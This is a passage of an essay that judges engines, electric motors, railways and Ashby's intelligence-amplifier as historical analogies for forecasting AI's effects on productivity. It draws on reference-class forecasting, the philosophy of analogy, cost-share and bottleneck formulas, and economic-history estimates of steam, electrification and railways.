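# Are engines, vehicles, microscopes and organisations a good guide to the effects of software and AI?

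## The question, and what makes a past case evidence about a new one

Economists, investors and governments want to know how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise output. AI is too new to have much of a record, so many of them argue from older inventions. Some compare it to the steam engine, a source of power that spread through industry over generations. Others compare it to the railways, which cost a great deal to build and then made transport cheap, or to the microscope, which made scientists better at finding things out. Engines and railways are amplifiers, which let a small human input control a much larger output. A company does something similar when one director's instruction sets thousands of people to work, so organisations belong among the comparisons too.

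These cases do not all suggest the same effects for AI, so a forecaster who picks one has settled much of the forecast before looking at AI itself. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explicitly examine which comparison to choose. They had only early measurements of generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or computer code on request), so they asked whether it is the same type of invention as the light bulb, the electric dynamo or the microscope. This approach is reasonable if the older case is evidence about the newer one, which raises the question of what would make it evidence.

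### A class of cases and a single analogy

Suppose that a town plans a library. The architect allows four months for the foundations, five for the frame and five for the interior, and arrives at fourteen months. She has taken the *inside view*: she has estimated from the details of the case at hand. A colleague ignores the drawings, looks up twenty libraries of about the same size in other towns, finds that they took twenty-one months on average, and forecasts twenty-one. He has taken the *outside view*, an estimate from the record of similar cases. His twenty libraries are a *reference class*, a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the outcome of a new case. (The figures are invented.)

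The colleague's forecast will usually be more accurate. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people base predictions on plans and scenarios and ignore past statistics. The architect's fourteen months don't allow for late steel or a wet winter. She could not have known which of these would affect her project, but most of the twenty towns had some such trouble, and their average includes the resulting delays. Bent Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a forecasting method for large projects based on this idea, which the American Planning Association recommended to planners in 2005. Collins explains in *The outside view* that, in the method's simplest form, the forecast is the average outcome of the class. The forecaster still has to decide which outcome to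 use. The colleague could have used the average overrun instead of the average duration; if the other towns ran 30% over their plans, he would have extended the architect's fourteen months to about eighteen.

In the McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. He recalls a team project of his own for which the outside view gave a grim forecast that proved very accurate, but he calls the accuracy a fluke and does not count it as support. People with opposing views can each choose a class that suits them. *The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 online essay, calls this habit "reference class tennis".

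Forecasters of AI often confuse a single analogy with a class of cases. Twenty libraries give an average and a spread, including how often a library takes three years, but one library gives a single number, with no way to tell whether it was typical. For inventions that changed whole economies, forecasters are much closer to having one library than twenty. Baily and colleagues adapt a list of sixteen such inventions from the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. The list spans some ten thousand years, from the domestication of plants through the waterwheel and the steam engine to the internet, but nobody has a series of output per hour for the early medieval waterwheel, for example. Once a forecaster removes the cases without usable figures, only a handful of analogies remain, and the value of each as evidence depends on an explanation of why things went as they did.

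An account of the mechanism behind past cases can show where a pattern stops holding, which gives it an advantage over a reference class. In the 2017 essay, the outside view is a kind of rough regression, useful mainly for exposing a variable the forecaster left out or a bias in the forecaster. When people understand the mechanism, they no longer need to argue about which class to use. The essay's example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Schools that earn rewards for test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching more. The mechanism also reveals an exception that an average over past targets would not have shown. A shoe manufacturer will not falsify its sales to shift a central bank's view of national output, because one manufacturer's sales barely move the total.

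### The test for a good analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out philosophers' main answers to this problem. An argument from analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, and a new case, the target. The two are known to be alike in some respects. The source has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target plausibly has it too.

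Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" among swans shares its formal properties with the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Each holds between a thing and itself, and holds in both directions. If it holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same. In 1785 Thomas Reid listed similarities between the other planets and the Earth. They orbit the sun and take their light from it, several have moons, and they rotate. He found it "not unreasonable to think" that they too might carry life. Susan Stebbing later thought the argument passable because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears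 to have rejected it because people were ignorant of most of the properties that might matter.

A new case can resemble a past one more closely and yet be less likely to share its outcome. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, and some people have inferred that Mars might support simple life. Antarctica is more like Mars today than like the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the earlier Mars is the better candidate.

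Mary Hesse's answer, from 1966, was to look at the connections inside each case before comparing the two. She set three requirements:

1. The two cases must share observable features.
2. In the source, the shared features must have a causal connection with the feature that the arguer wants to project, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.
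3. Nobody must have shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Physicists built the theory of heat conduction by treating heat as a flowing fluid. A fluid is neither created nor destroyed as it flows. On Hesse's account, the analogy became unacceptable under her third requirement once physicists learned that this is not true of heat.

All three requirements are a little too strict. The first would exclude mathematics, where analogies between structures work well even though there is nothing to observe. The second would exclude Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, from its colour to its power to melt metals, and inferred that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods. He had a strong correlation but knew of no cause linking the twelve to the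 thirteenth, and he asked for an experiment. The third is too strict because what counts as an "essential" difference depends on what the arguer is trying to infer. A box differs from a rectangle in ways that look essential, yet the fact that a square encloses the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter is a good reason to suspect that a cube encloses the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

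Paul Bartha's 2010 version fixes this. He asks for a clear connection in the source, such as a cause, a proof or a stable correlation, between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer in the target. He also asks for some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which above all requires that the two have no critical difference. For the box, one would write out the proof about rectangles, list the assumptions it uses, and check whether any are known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. One can ignore differences that play no part in the proof.

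A forecaster might argue that AI, like steam, will take decades to raise output, because both need large investments, attract speculators and frighten skilled workers. None of these similarities explains why steam was slow, so they don't support the conclusion, and adding more like them wouldn't help. The forecaster needs to identify what delayed steam and check whether AI has a counterpart. If the cause was expensive fuel, AI must need an input that is expensive in the same way, and computer chips or electricity might qualify. If the cause was the need to rebuild factories, the counterpart is the reorganisation of offices. If the cause has no counterpart in AI, steam's delay is not evidence that AI will be slow too.

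Franklin's case also shows how reasoning from a class of cases relates to reasoning by analogy. When many cases show the same regularity, the correlation can support a forecast even if nobody yet knows the mechanism. Two or three cases are too few to show much of a correlation, so a forecast based on them has to rest entirely on the causal explanation.

### Four questions, judged one at a time

"What will AI do to the economy?" combines several questions, four of which matter here. A past case may help answer one of them but not the others.

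- *How fast does use spread?* This concerns the share of firms, workers or households that have taken the technology up, year by year.
- *How much does each use gain?* A firm that has adopted a machine may save half the cost of a task, or a twentieth, or nothing.
- *Whom does it displace?* Some machines help a worker. Others are substitutes, which do the task in place of the person or animal that did it before.
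- *Does the growth rate change?* Output per hour may rise once and then go on growing as before, or it may go on growing faster.

The answers can differ within a single technology. By the end of the 1940s engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design, and the cost of computing had begun to fall steadily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the surge in productivity economists attribute to information technology came some fifty years later. They explain such delays partly by the need for complementary investment in new buildings, skills, software and working methods. A forecaster in 1970 who used the falling price of computing to predict when productivity would surge would have been wrong by decades.

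The microscope replaced no large trade, so it offers almost no evidence about job displacement, whatever it shows about research. The discussion under *The Outside View isn't magic* includes an example of a regularity with limited use. Rich people buy nearly every successful innovation first, then the price falls and everyone else buys it. This is a reasonable basis for guessing who will buy the next innovation first, but it gives no reason to expect that innovation to resemble earlier ones in unconnected respects, such as the number of jobs it destroys.

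Whether a comparison is valid depends on the question it is used to answer. This follows from the objection to Hesse. If what is essential varies with the inference, a difference that undermines an inference about jobs may not affect one about adoption.

Some differences only change the size of an effect. Suppose that in the old cases cheaper machine power always raised the demand for people to mind the machines. An engine with ten times the power might raise that demand by more or by less, and a forecaster could try to adjust for it. But if an engine minded itself, the relation between mach power and the demand for minders would no longer hold, and no adjustment of its size would restore it. The self-minding engine has a *difference in kind*, which is a property of the new case that makes a relation observed in the old cases stop holding, rather than only changing its size. The heat that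 broke the fluid analogy had one too. Anyone who claims that AI is different in kind therefore needs to name both the property and the relation it breaks, and saying that AI is unprecedented does neither.

### Level effects and growth effects

The fourth question needs more care than the others because a temporary rise in growth and a lasting one look alike at first. Baily and colleagues use the light bulb to show the difference. Once a cheap and durable bulb was available, workplaces adopted it one after another, and people saw their work better and had fewer accidents. The gain was worthwhile because nearly all work needs light. During adoption, output per hour grew faster than it otherwise would have. Once every workplace had bulbs, growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour stayed higher than it would have been without them. This one-time rise in output per hour is a *level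 effect*. A *growth effect* is a lasting rise in the rate at which output per hour grows.

Suppose output per hour grows at 2% a year, and an invention adds 5% to its level over twenty years of adoption. Growth is about 2.25% during those years, then returns to 2%. Now suppose a second invention raises growth to 2.25% permanently. After twenty years, either invention would leave output per hour about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. After a hundred years, the gain is still 5% with the first invention but 28% with the second. An economist looking at the figures in year twenty cannot tell which kind of invention produced them unless she knows something about the invention itself.

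Most of the famous inventions fall into a middle case, the *general-purpose technology*. Many industries use such a technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The computer, for example, led to office software, cash machines and internet routers. Each follow-on invention has a light-bulb effect of its own, and according to Baily and colleagues, the overlap of many such effects keeps growth high for longer. Growth stays high as long as new uses keep coming, which may be for decades but not necessarily for ever. Even the light bulb does not fit its category perfectly, since, as they note, demand for electric light helped to bring about central power stations, which went on to serve many other uses.

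The 2% in the example already includes the effects of earlier inventions. Baily and colleagues observe that if the contribution of older AI methods and other information technology is fading, generative AI will have to match that contribution just to keep productivity growth at its recent rate. A new technology can therefore have a real effect without raising the measured growth rate.

### The cost-share rule and the bottleneck formula

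For the size of a level effect there is a simple rule, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Hulten in 1978. Suppose that bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs in an economy and a machine halves the cost of bookkeeping. The saving is half of 2%, or 1% of total cost, so the same resources now produce about 1% more. In general, and to a first approximation,

gain in productivity ≈ (share of total cost affected) × (proportion of that cost saved).

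This *cost-share rule* combines the first two of the four questions. How far use has spread determines the share of cost affected, and how much each use gains determines the proportion saved. The rule also limits how large a gain to expect. A machine that did the bookkeeping for free would raise productivity by only about 2%, because bookkeeping accounted for only about 2% of costs.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the rule to AI in a well-known estimate. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an online critique, reduces the estimate to this one multiplication and objects that if AI makes research itself more productive, some of its effect will come through new inventions, which a calculation of savings on existing tasks misses. That is a fair objection to using the rule to answer the fourth question, but not to using it to measure the savings themselves.

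The rule is an approximation for small changes. For large ones it helps to think of a process in which some of the work becomes faster and the rest does not. Let a job take one day, let a share *s* of the work become *k* times faster, and let the remainder take as long as before. The new time is (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* days, and so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With half the work ten times faster, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, and the speed-up is 1.8. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. The part that has not become faster is the *bottleneck*, and it soon matters more than anything else:

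| Share of the work that becomes faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Along the middle row, making the machine another ten times better raises the speed-up from 1.8 to just under 2, and a perfect machine would add almost nothing more. The gains down a column are large. Once *k* is at all large, a forecaster will generally learn more from finding out how many more tasks AI will take on than from finding out how good it will become at the tasks it already does.

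If every hour of work costs the same, work that becomes *k* times faster saves a proportion 1 − 1/*k* of its cost. Putting that saving into the cost-share rule gives nearly the same answer as the bottleneck formula whenever the total saving is small. For the bookkeeping example, both give 1%. For the job with *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the rule gives a gain of 45% and the formula a gain of 82%, so the rule should not be used for a change that large.

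The formula also assumes that the job always needs the fast work and the slow work in the same proportions. Often people can rearrange a job so that more of it runs through the fast part. If they do this so that spending on each part stays at half of the total (economists call this the Cobb–Douglas case), the gain is the square root of ten, about 3.2 instead of 1.8. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which neither *s* nor *k* measures. This matters as much in research as in factories. If software does half of a laboratory's work ten times faster while the experiments run at their old pace, results come 1.8 times as fast, unless the scientists find a way to run fewer experiments for each result.

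## Engines: steam power and the electric motor

### Ashby's intelligence-amplifier

The comparison between thinking machines and engines is almost as old as the computer. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) proposed a machine that would solve problems too hard for any human being, and he took the steam engine as his model. He supposed that when the Romans needed great strength, they looked for strong slaves and may have thought of breeding stronger ones. People got much further once James Watt's engine let them use power that already existed in nature. By Ashby's figures, a workman had a thousand horsepower available, ten thousand times the tenth of a horsepower or so that his muscles supplied. A device that multiplied intelligence by the same factor would raise an ordinary person's IQ from 100 to a million.

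An engineer of the Middle Ages would have called this impossible, because nobody gets more work out of a lever or a pulley than he puts in. Ashby answers that the process has two stages. A factory's stoker first uses a little of his own energy to lift coal into the furnace. Then the coal burns, and its energy turns the factory's wheels. Neither stage creates energy, but the energy in the coal doesn't depend on the effort of lifting it, so a little of the stoker's energy can release far more from the coal.

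To extend the comparison to intelligence, Ashby needed a counterpart to the coal. He argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones, and that possible answers are very easy to produce. A doodling child may write a correct equation by accident, but he is not a mathematician, because he writes wrong equations just as readily. Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code of left and right turns, spell out one such correct equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. He proposed combining a generator that produces possibilities at random with a selector that rejects them until some condition holds. The designer chooses the condition and builds the selector, which can then do far more selecting than the designer did.

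Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who needs a plumber and knows two of them makes a one-bit choice. A secretary who then finds that plumber among the 50,000 numbers in the directory makes a 15.6-bit choice, because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. Directors who appoint a personnel manager to choose the rest of the staff amplify their selection in the same way. Ashby also had a working device, the Homeostat, with four boxes of components and four needles. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, it changed its own settings until they did, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

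The parallel holds for the point Ashby most wanted to make, that a machine can do more than its designer. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* gives the example of a chess program. If the programmer lists every good move, the program can play no better than he does, but a program that works out more alternatives than he can and records which ones succeeded may eventually beat him. An editor's introduction to Ashby's paper, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, mentions a program that had just beaten the world backgammon champion.

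An engine that burns twice as much coal does roughly twice the work, but the results of Ashby's machine are not proportional to its supply. The parallel fails here, and he spent the second half of his paper on the difficulty. If a problem has a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible values, testing every combination at one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. A machine that tested a million combinations every microsecond would shorten that number by only twelve digits. But if the machine can settle each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one a second.

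Ashby expected many real problems to be partly of this easier kind, and he described other ways to shorten a search. For example, the astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months by calculating on paper, when a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. The gain from an intelligence-amplifier therefore depends on the structure of the problem and has no single ratio like the workman's ten thousand to one.

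A selector also needs a condition to select for, whereas a stoker can fuel a steam engine without specifying one. Ashby imagined asking his machine for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine might meet all three conditions in a way nobody would accept, because they leave out everything else people care about.

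Ashby's analogy supports a claim about what is possible but gives no timeline. An investor who wants to know when such a machine would become profitable has to look at the history of actual engines.

### Steam before and after 1850

Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam had most of its effect on British productivity in the second half of the nineteenth century. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004) attributes the delay to the expense of running the engines. Thomas Newcomen's earlier engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century 2. Each step cut coal use by about 60%.

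High-pressure steam engines took decades to spread from Cornwall to Lancashire. The engineer Woolf pioneered them in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive there and the tin mines needed power. In Lancashire, coal was cheap and cotton mills needed reliable engines above all, so high pressure did not pay until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. The theory of heat did not explain why high pressure saves fuel until after 1850.

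Mill owners also had a cheap alternative in water power. Water supplied 70,000 horsepower in Britain in 1760, against 5,000 from steam, and steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 165,000. Water power grew to 230,000 horsepower in 1870, although steam by then supplied about two million. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so a mill on a good river had little reason to switch. The cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

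To measure the effect on the whole economy, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its causes. Steam could contribute in two ways: each worker could have more steam power, and each horsepower could become cheaper. He calculated the first contribution by multiplying steam's share of national income by the growth of horsepower per worker. For stationary engines from 1870 to 1910 these were 2.2% and 3.9% a year, which gives about 0.09 of a percentage point a year. For the second, he took the fall in the yearly cost of a horsepower, about £3.90 after adjusting for inflation, and multiplied it by the 9.66 million horsepower in use. The saving came to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output, which is about 0.05 of a point a year when spread over forty years. Stationary engines therefore contributed 0.14 of a point a year. With similar estimates for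 railways and steamships, his results in percentage points a year are:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added little to economic growth before 1830. Steam power per worker was growing by about 4% a year, but income from engines was at most 0.4% of national income, and by the cost-share rule even fast growth in so small a share barely changes the total. Steam's contribution to growth peaked some eighty years after Watt's patent. Even then, it was smaller than the 0.68 percentage points a year that Crafts reports for computers and communications equipment in the United States from 1974 to 1990. On these figures, a forecaster who expects AI to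 be "as big as steam" is expecting it to add less than half a percentage point a year to growth. But steam's effect lasted for decades, and its contributions from 1830 to 1910 together raised output per worker by about 28%.

Crafts's method leaves out any benefit that steam brought to other industries without earning its owners anything. For example, the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, ran more smoothly than its predecessors and may have helped factories grow larger. Including such benefits would probably raise the later figures more than the earlier ones, since inventors had developed the main early advances in textile machinery for other forms of power.

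The method may also overstate steam's contribution. Robert Fogel, who studied the American railways, argued that money not spent on a new technology would have earned a normal return elsewhere, so only the cost savings should count. His approach lowers the figure for 1850–70 from 0.41 to 0.21, but the peak stays in the same period.

### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

The electric motor was also slow to raise productivity, for a different reason. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo generates electric current), Paul David (1990) used the motor's history to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly at the time, despite rapid invention in microelectronics and communications. The details about American factories come largely from Warren Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*.

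A steam-powered factory usually had a single engine. It turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. A large plant had thousands of drip oilers, which the machine operators filled every day.

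Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept all the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms in this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. In the 1890s some factories switched to *group drive*, in which a motor turns a short shaft for one group of machines, so that a department can stop or work late on its own. The General Electric works at Schenectady had 43 such motors. A few factories used *unit drive*, with a separate motor for each machine, before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

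Cheaper power can explain little of what factories gained. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost. Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machinery, including equipment and maintenance, at certainly less than a tenth of production cost and probably nearer a twentieth. Even if driving the machines had cost nothing, the cost-share rule would give a gain of only about 5%. Yet the engineer F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker advocated electric drive and relied on factories that had chosen it, so his figures may overstate the gains. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power.

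Most of the gain came from changes owners could make once the shafts were gone. They could place machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Cranes could move along the space under the roof, and workers could carry portable tools to a heavy piece instead of hauling the piece to a machine. More light reached the floor, and less greasy dust fell on it. A machine could run at the best speed for its job because belts no longer slipped, and an owner could add a new wing without rehanging the shafts in the old one.

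### The surge of the 1920s and the arguments over its cause

Productivity in American factories rose sharply once this reorganisation was well under way. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, or 76% over the decade. In the series that Devine uses, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in ten years. This fits the account of electrification well, since a better layout gets more out of the same machines and unit drive removed the need for heavy shafts and strong roofs.

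But David and Wright do not think electricity alone explains the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914, until the war and then new laws ended it. Relative to other prices, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. Expensive labour also gave owners a stronger reason to reorganise their factories. In the same decade, Henry Ford's assembly methods spread quickly, partly because Ford was happy to explain them to others. David and Wright treat those methods as part of electrification, but someone who counted them as a separate invention would give electricity less credit.

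Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could be electricity or higher wages, since both affected nearly all industries. Comparing industries is more informative. Those that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, and the link grew stronger over the 1920s, though this is still a correlation. The most important evidence is missing, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many factories had group drive and how many had unit drive. Devine inferred the dates from engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of the power companies.

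There is also a dispute about whether the dynamo is a good guide to later technologies. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) found that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to American growth before 1995. If he is right, computers took less time than the dynamo to contribute to growth, and the puzzle David set out to explain arose partly from high expectations. David himself did not offer a fixed timetable. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, he stresses that the shift from one system of technology to another depends on circumstances and on the path already taken.

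### Why the engines took so long, and what applies to software

The delays had several causes, and some have a much closer counterpart in software than others.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because the engines were immature. Devine points out that a factory owner who switched from water to steam had to reorganise far less than one who switched to electric drive. He could leave the machines where they were and turn the same shafts with an engine. He needed a cheaper engine, which depended on better boilers and a better understanding of heat. Electric motors were also immature at first, but for a shorter time. Before 1885 they usually had less than one horsepower, and for many years the cheap and simple alternating-current motor could not easily change speed.

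Software can also be immature, and a program that makes too many mistakes may be useless for a job, however cheap it is. But improvements to software reach users more easily than improvements to steam engines did. A mill owner who wanted to burn less coal had to buy a new engine or boiler, while a software company can send a better version to the computers its customers already own. An immature program may delay the gains for years, but once it is good enough, customers can use it without replacing their equipment.

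Electric drive spread slowly partly because factories last a long time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old steam-powered mill costs 90 pence to run for each roll of cloth. A new electric mill would cost 70 pence to run plus 25 pence for the building and equipment, or 95 in all. The owner of the old mill keeps it, because he has already paid to build it and compares only its running cost of 90 pence with the 95. Someone without a mill compares the 95 pence with the full cost of a new steam mill, say 115, and builds the electric one. David and Wright attribute much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to owners keeping old plants that still worked, which were unprofitable to replace. Investment was high in the 1920s, so many owners were building anyway and could design their factories for motors.

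This cause of delay is much weaker for users of software, who rarely need a new building to start using a new program. But a bank whose old record system still works faces the same calculation as the mill owner, and the companies that supply AI need data centres and power stations that take years to build.

People also had to learn what the motor was good for. For most of the 1880s and 1890s, factory owners saw electricity as a convenient way to bring power to the building. Machine tool makers had to redesign their products. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line for unit drive, and in 1928 a textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Power companies tried to speed up the learning. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them for free.

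This cause has the closest counterpart in software. A company that gives its clerks a faster program but keeps the same forms and approvals in the same order is like the mill whose new motor turned the old line shaft. Learning to reorganise may take less time than it did with motors, because a company can try a new sequence of approvals for a week and go back if it fails, whereas moving heavy machinery is expensive. Software might also help plan the reorganisation, which a motor could not do. These are reasons to expect a shorter delay than electricity's forty years, but they aren't enough to estimate its length.

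### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Suppose that a factory has 100 workers who make 100 tables a week. The owner takes ten of them off production for a year to plan a new layout, move the machines and train the others. The factory now makes 90 tables a week and still pays 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have in fact produced something valuable, but statisticians count tables and do not count a better layout. When the ten return, the 100 workers make 115 tables a week. Measured productivity jumps by 28% from its low point, although the new layout has improved it by only 15%. On a graph the line dips and then rises above its starting level, roughly like the letter J, so economists call the pattern the *productivity J-curve*. During the dip,

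measured productivity = (total output − unrecorded investment) / number of workers.

The statistics therefore understate productivity while firms are making these complementary investments and overstate its growth when the investments pay off. A newsletter essay, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, notes that learning and investment may make an important innovation seem to slow productivity growth at first.

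This explanation only partly fits the dates of the poor decades before 1919. Motors drove so little machinery in 1899 that few factories can have been reorganising for electricity in the 1890s, and slow adoption is a simpler explanation for those years. Unrecorded investment could have mattered more after 1909, when a quarter of the capacity was electric and the share was rising fast. A new engine also does not always bring a dip. When American railways replaced steam locomotives with diesels, the amount of transport they provided did not fall.

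A forecaster can easily misuse the J-curve. If a company has spent heavily on AI and its productivity has not risen, it may be making investments that will raise its productivity later, or it may have bought something of little use. The productivity figure is the same in both cases, so the forecaster would also have to find out what the company's staff have been doing, such as how many hours they spent on training and new procedures, and whether companies that started earlier have begun to benefit.

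### Engines that helped to make engines

Steam engines and electric motors both helped to produce what they needed. In 1760 the typical steam engine was a Newcomen engine at a mine. Many of these pumped water out of coal mines, which let miners dig deeper for the coal that engines burned. At General Electric's Schenectady works, electric motors drove the machines that made electrical equipment. This looks like a loop that could speed up without limit, since cheaper power lowers the cost of making engines, which makes power cheaper again.

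How strong the loop is depends on how much of the cost of an engine is the cost of power. Call that share *s*, and suppose that some invention makes power 1% cheaper. Engines then become *s*% cheaper to make. If the price of power depended on nothing but the price of engines, power would become cheaper by another *s*%, which would make engines cheaper again, and so on. For small changes the total is

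1 + *s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *s*).

Devine's figure for the cost of driving machinery, about a twentieth, gives *s* = 0.05 and a total of 1.05. The loop turns a saving of 1% into one of 1.05% and then fades out. At *s* = 0.5 it would double the original saving, and as *s* approaches 1 the total grows without limit. Engines were far from that point because metal, labour and buildings made up most of their cost.

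The calculation covers only the cost of making more engines of the same design. Engines contributed much less to better designs. Watt, Woolf, the boiler makers and the scientists who worked out the theory of heat reduced the coal needed from 30 pounds to 2, and a steam engine could do hardly any of that work.

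## Vehicles: railways, tractors and the displaced horse

When engineers put the steam engine on wheels, they let people travel much faster than they could on foot. They also built a substitute for the horses that pulled coaches and wagons. The same machine can therefore amplify the abilities of the people who use it and displace the animals or people who did the work before.

Even the gain to travellers and shippers is hard to measure. Economists have studied the American railways for more than sixty years, and their estimates of what the country would have lost without railways in 1890 range from about 3% to about 27% of national output.

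### Fogel's social saving

Robert Fogel pointed out that the widespread use of railways does not prove they were important, though historians used to assume it did. If trains had been a tiny fraction cheaper than canal boats and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic while making the country hardly any richer.

Fogel measured the gain in a book of 1964, with a method that Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reviews in detail. The *social saving* of the railways in a given year is the extra cost of moving exactly the same goods between the same places without them:

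social saving = (price without railways − price with railways) × quantity moved with railways.

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Fogel calculated the social saving for 1890.

1. He began with farm products that travelled between regions. If wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Canals were a much better alternative, and with them the saving was about 1%.
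2. He added farm shipments within regions, where many farms were far from water. Replacing wagons accounted for 85% of his total saving in farm transport, although boats would have covered most of the distance.
3. He allowed for people adapting. No farmer pays more to cart wheat than the wheat is worth, so some land would have gone out of use. Fogel also studied maps as a canal engineer would and found room for 37 more canals, 5,000 miles in all. With such adjustments, the saving within regions fell to as little as 0.8% of national output.
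4. He extended the results roughly to all freight, though not to passengers. Even without the adjustments, the total was no more than 4.7% of national output.

Fogel concluded that the railways were not indispensable. Albert Fishlow made similar estimates and found that the busy trunk lines provided only 8% of the saving, because they mostly followed routes that already had good water transport.

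One objection is that the formula counts savings on journeys that nobody would have made at the old price. Suppose a coach fare of £10 becomes a train fare of £1, and a man who travelled once a year now travels ten times. The formula puts his saving at £9 on each of ten journeys, or £90. But he would never have spent £100 on coaches. If he spends £10 a year on travel whatever the fare, his benefit is £10 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, or about £23. Fogel later accepted the point. With this kind of demand, his estimate of the saving for farm products falls by 28%. The fall is smaller than in the example because the price difference was smaller.

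Paul David objected in 1969 that the formula leaves out benefits in other industries. If a firm's unit costs fall as it grows, cheap transport lets it sell more widely and so produce at lower cost. David thought the full benefit might be ten times Fogel's figure, but he named no industries. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example, because it could hardly have served its customers by canal. Its 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. The example shows that such benefits existed, but not that they brought the total anywhere near ten times Fogel's figure.

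### Market access

Fogel decided case by case which land farmers would have abandoned. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, let the price of farmland settle the matter. A simple comparison of counties with and without a railway would mislead, because a new line also affects distant counties that can now trade along it. They therefore calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and combined the results in a measure called *market access*. For any one county,

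market access ≈ the sum, over all other counties, of (population) × (cost of shipping there)^−θ.

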